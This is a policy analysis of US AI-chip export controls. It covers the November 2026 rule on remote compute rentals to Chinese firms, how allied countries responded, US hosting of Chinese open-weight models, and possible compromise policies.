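A Chinese developer that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia raises American market share as much as any other customer. A government that cared only about market share would not restrict such rentals, and for years American law didn't. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a November 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the lack of restrictions to a 2009 opinion that providing computing power over a network isn't an export. The Commerce Department confirmed this in 2014.

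The resulting rules were odd. From January 2026 a Chinese company could apply to import H200s to Beijing with some chance of approval. If it applied to put the same chips in its own data centre in Malaysia, it could expect a refusal, but it needed no licence to rent them from a Malaysian company.

The November 2026 rule follows the compute measure. It controls chips bound for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or the other countries under American arms embargoes. It does not control the rental service itself, which leaves the 2009 opinion largely standing. The separate licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the tenants are, because officials see a high risk that chips there will be diverted.

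The provisions don't all take effect at the same time. The dates below follow from the periods that Morrison Foerster gives.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new chips going to data centres with significant Chinese use | From 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for chips going to the five named countries | From 19 November 2026 |
| Grace period for qualifying shipments already on their way | Until about 19 December 2026 |
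| End of public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese companies to get a licence | About 17 February 2027 |

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. A training run that takes 100,000 H100s 90 days would take 750 of them about 33 years, so a Chinese company could not rent a frontier training cluster without a licence. But the limit applies to a single data centre, or several linked ones that work as one, so the company could apparently rent 700 chips in each of a hundred unlinked sites. Those 70,000 chips would be nearly useless for one large training run, though they could run thousands of small experiments. If Jared Kaplan is right that progress now depends mostly on finding better algorithms, this is a serious gap in the rule.

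The rule also covers changes of tenant. If a data centre in Thailand buys chips for local customers and later rents a thousand of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence at that point. Data centres that already have Chinese tenants are threatened with "future export restrictions" if they don't get a licence in time.

Two exemptions soften the rule. Companies with headquarters in the United States can still send chips to their own sites in the five countries if the exporter files monthly reports, and recommendation systems for online shops and social media don't count towards the limit. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the Commerce Department threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licensing rules. The exemption for recommendation systems will be hard to police because a Chinese tenant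 that, like Meta, both runs such systems and develops frontier models could move work between the two.

For now, the United States probably loses almost no market share because of the rule. Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone, so another customer will buy any that a Malaysian landlord can't. American cloud companies may even gain share, since they can expand in the five countries more easily than local competitors. The United States would lose share later if supply caught up with demand and Huawei had chips to export.

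The countries most affected have so far chosen to cooperate. Malaysia told its data centres to comply with US AI chip rules, although the industry has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment since 2021 and analysts expect closer scrutiny to slow its growth (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their links to the country to evade other countries' laws, and that it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

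This is better evidence of American power over customers than the withdrawal of Fable 5 is, because foreign governments are accepting a disadvantage to keep their access to American chips. As with the Emirates, Washington's power comes from controlling future supply.

It is too early to say how much of their rented compute Chinese developers will lose. The largest effects can't come before the February deadline, and the Commerce Department could grant licences or change the limit after the comment period.

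### Chinese models on American chips

The American export programme treats chips and models as one package, but a customer who buys an American data centre can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and run it there. Bresnick and two co-authors argue that American success in one layer of the stack is therefore undermining American aims in another. Nvidia publishes tools that help companies run Chinese models on its chips. American hosting companies such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks sell access to those models around the world. Chinese developers would struggle to reach these customers otherwise, because Huawei has so few chips to export.

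The price gap on Vercel suggests that when customers switch from closed American models to open Chinese ones, the main financial effect is that American developers lose revenue, and Chinese developers get little of it. Suppose a Brazilian company moves work that costs $120 on a closed American model to an open Chinese one at a twelfth of the price, and pays an American host $10. If the host passes 20 percent of that to the Chinese developer (an invented rate), American companies' income falls from $120 to $8 and the Chinese developer earns $2. The example exaggerates the American loss, because customers tend to keep expensive models for harder work. Chinese developers gain more in influence over what programmers build on than in revenue.

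A government that measured its share of the chip market would welcome Kimi K3, as Nvidia does, while one that measured its share of the model market would see it as a threat. A government that cared about computing power would worry less about which model a Brazilian company uses than about whose chips run it. When American companies host DeepSeek's models, DeepSeek can use more of its own chips for research. If they stopped, DeepSeek would have to serve those customers itself or lose them.

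The US government has let American companies host Chinese models, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release open-weight models. In July 2026 an industry letter defended open-weight models. Companies that sell chips or hosting gain from free models, so industry support for open weights isn't neutral evidence that they serve the national interest.

A ban on hosting Chinese models in the United States would probably achieve little. Customers could download the weights and run them on Nvidia chips they already own, or use a host in another country. American hosts would lose the business, and Chinese developers would lose some licence fees but keep most of their users.

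A good American open-weight model would increase America's market share, because customers who want to run a model themselves would have an alternative to Kimi and Qwen. But Chinese developers could also download it and get the result of an American training run. They would still need chips to serve it to many users, so the release would reduce America's lead in models more than its lead in the amount of AI work it can do. The risk to the lead in models is smallest if the open model is about as good as the best Chinese one. Releasing the strongest American model would win more users but eliminate that lead.

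### Policies that serve both aims

Some policies raise both market share and the compute lead, and require no decision about China. More high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging would let Nvidia serve foreign customers without making American developers wait. More electricity in the United States would let American companies install chips sooner.

Tighter controls on Chinese chip manufacturing also serve both aims, because they reduce the number of chips that Huawei can sell and that Chinese developers can use. Part of the November rule tightens these controls. Chip factories already had to presume that certain advanced designs were restricted AI chips unless they could show otherwise. The rule narrows the ways they can overcome that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. This makes it harder for Huawei to get dies from TSMC as it did in 2023 and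 2024. Controls on chipmaking machines, however, reduce American toolmakers' own market share.

Many proposals combine the aims by treating China separately from other countries, as David Feith did in his Senate testimony. The Foundation for American Innovation's case for exports fits this approach. It wants American companies to gain revenue and data from the world market, most of which is outside China. The United States can compete for customers there without selling any advanced chips to Chinese developers.

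Another approach is to give American buyers priority. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to China. The Senate included it in a defence bill, but Congress dropped it from the final version. Huang endorsed the principle in his December statement to the Senate, and the H200 rule of January 2026 adopted a weaker form of it. Such priority protects the compute lead only while chips are scarce.

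Another compromise would be to rent Chinese companies chips in American data centres. American companies would earn the revenue, and Washington could cut off access within hours, which it can't do once Nvidia has delivered chips to China. But a Chinese developer could train a model on the rented chips and copy the weights to China before losing access. Renting is therefore much safer for inference than for training, and data-centre operators would have to know which their customers were doing.

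A limit on the ratio between the two countries' compute would address the conflict more directly. Sacks wanted a large gap but didn't say how large. Suppose Washington wanted American companies to add at least ten times as much compute as Chinese companies in 2026. Nvidia was on course to sell about 23 million H100-equivalents that year. If American companies bought 16 million of them, Chinese companies could add 1.6 million from all sources. Huawei's output would account for 880,000 of those. If smuggling and other Chinese chipmakers supplied another 400,000 (an invented figure), Nvidia could sell China about 320,000 H200s.

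The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would exceed that limit. With a target of eight to one, Nvidia could sell about 720,000, so the 600,000 would be within the limit. The answer would change again if officials counted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.
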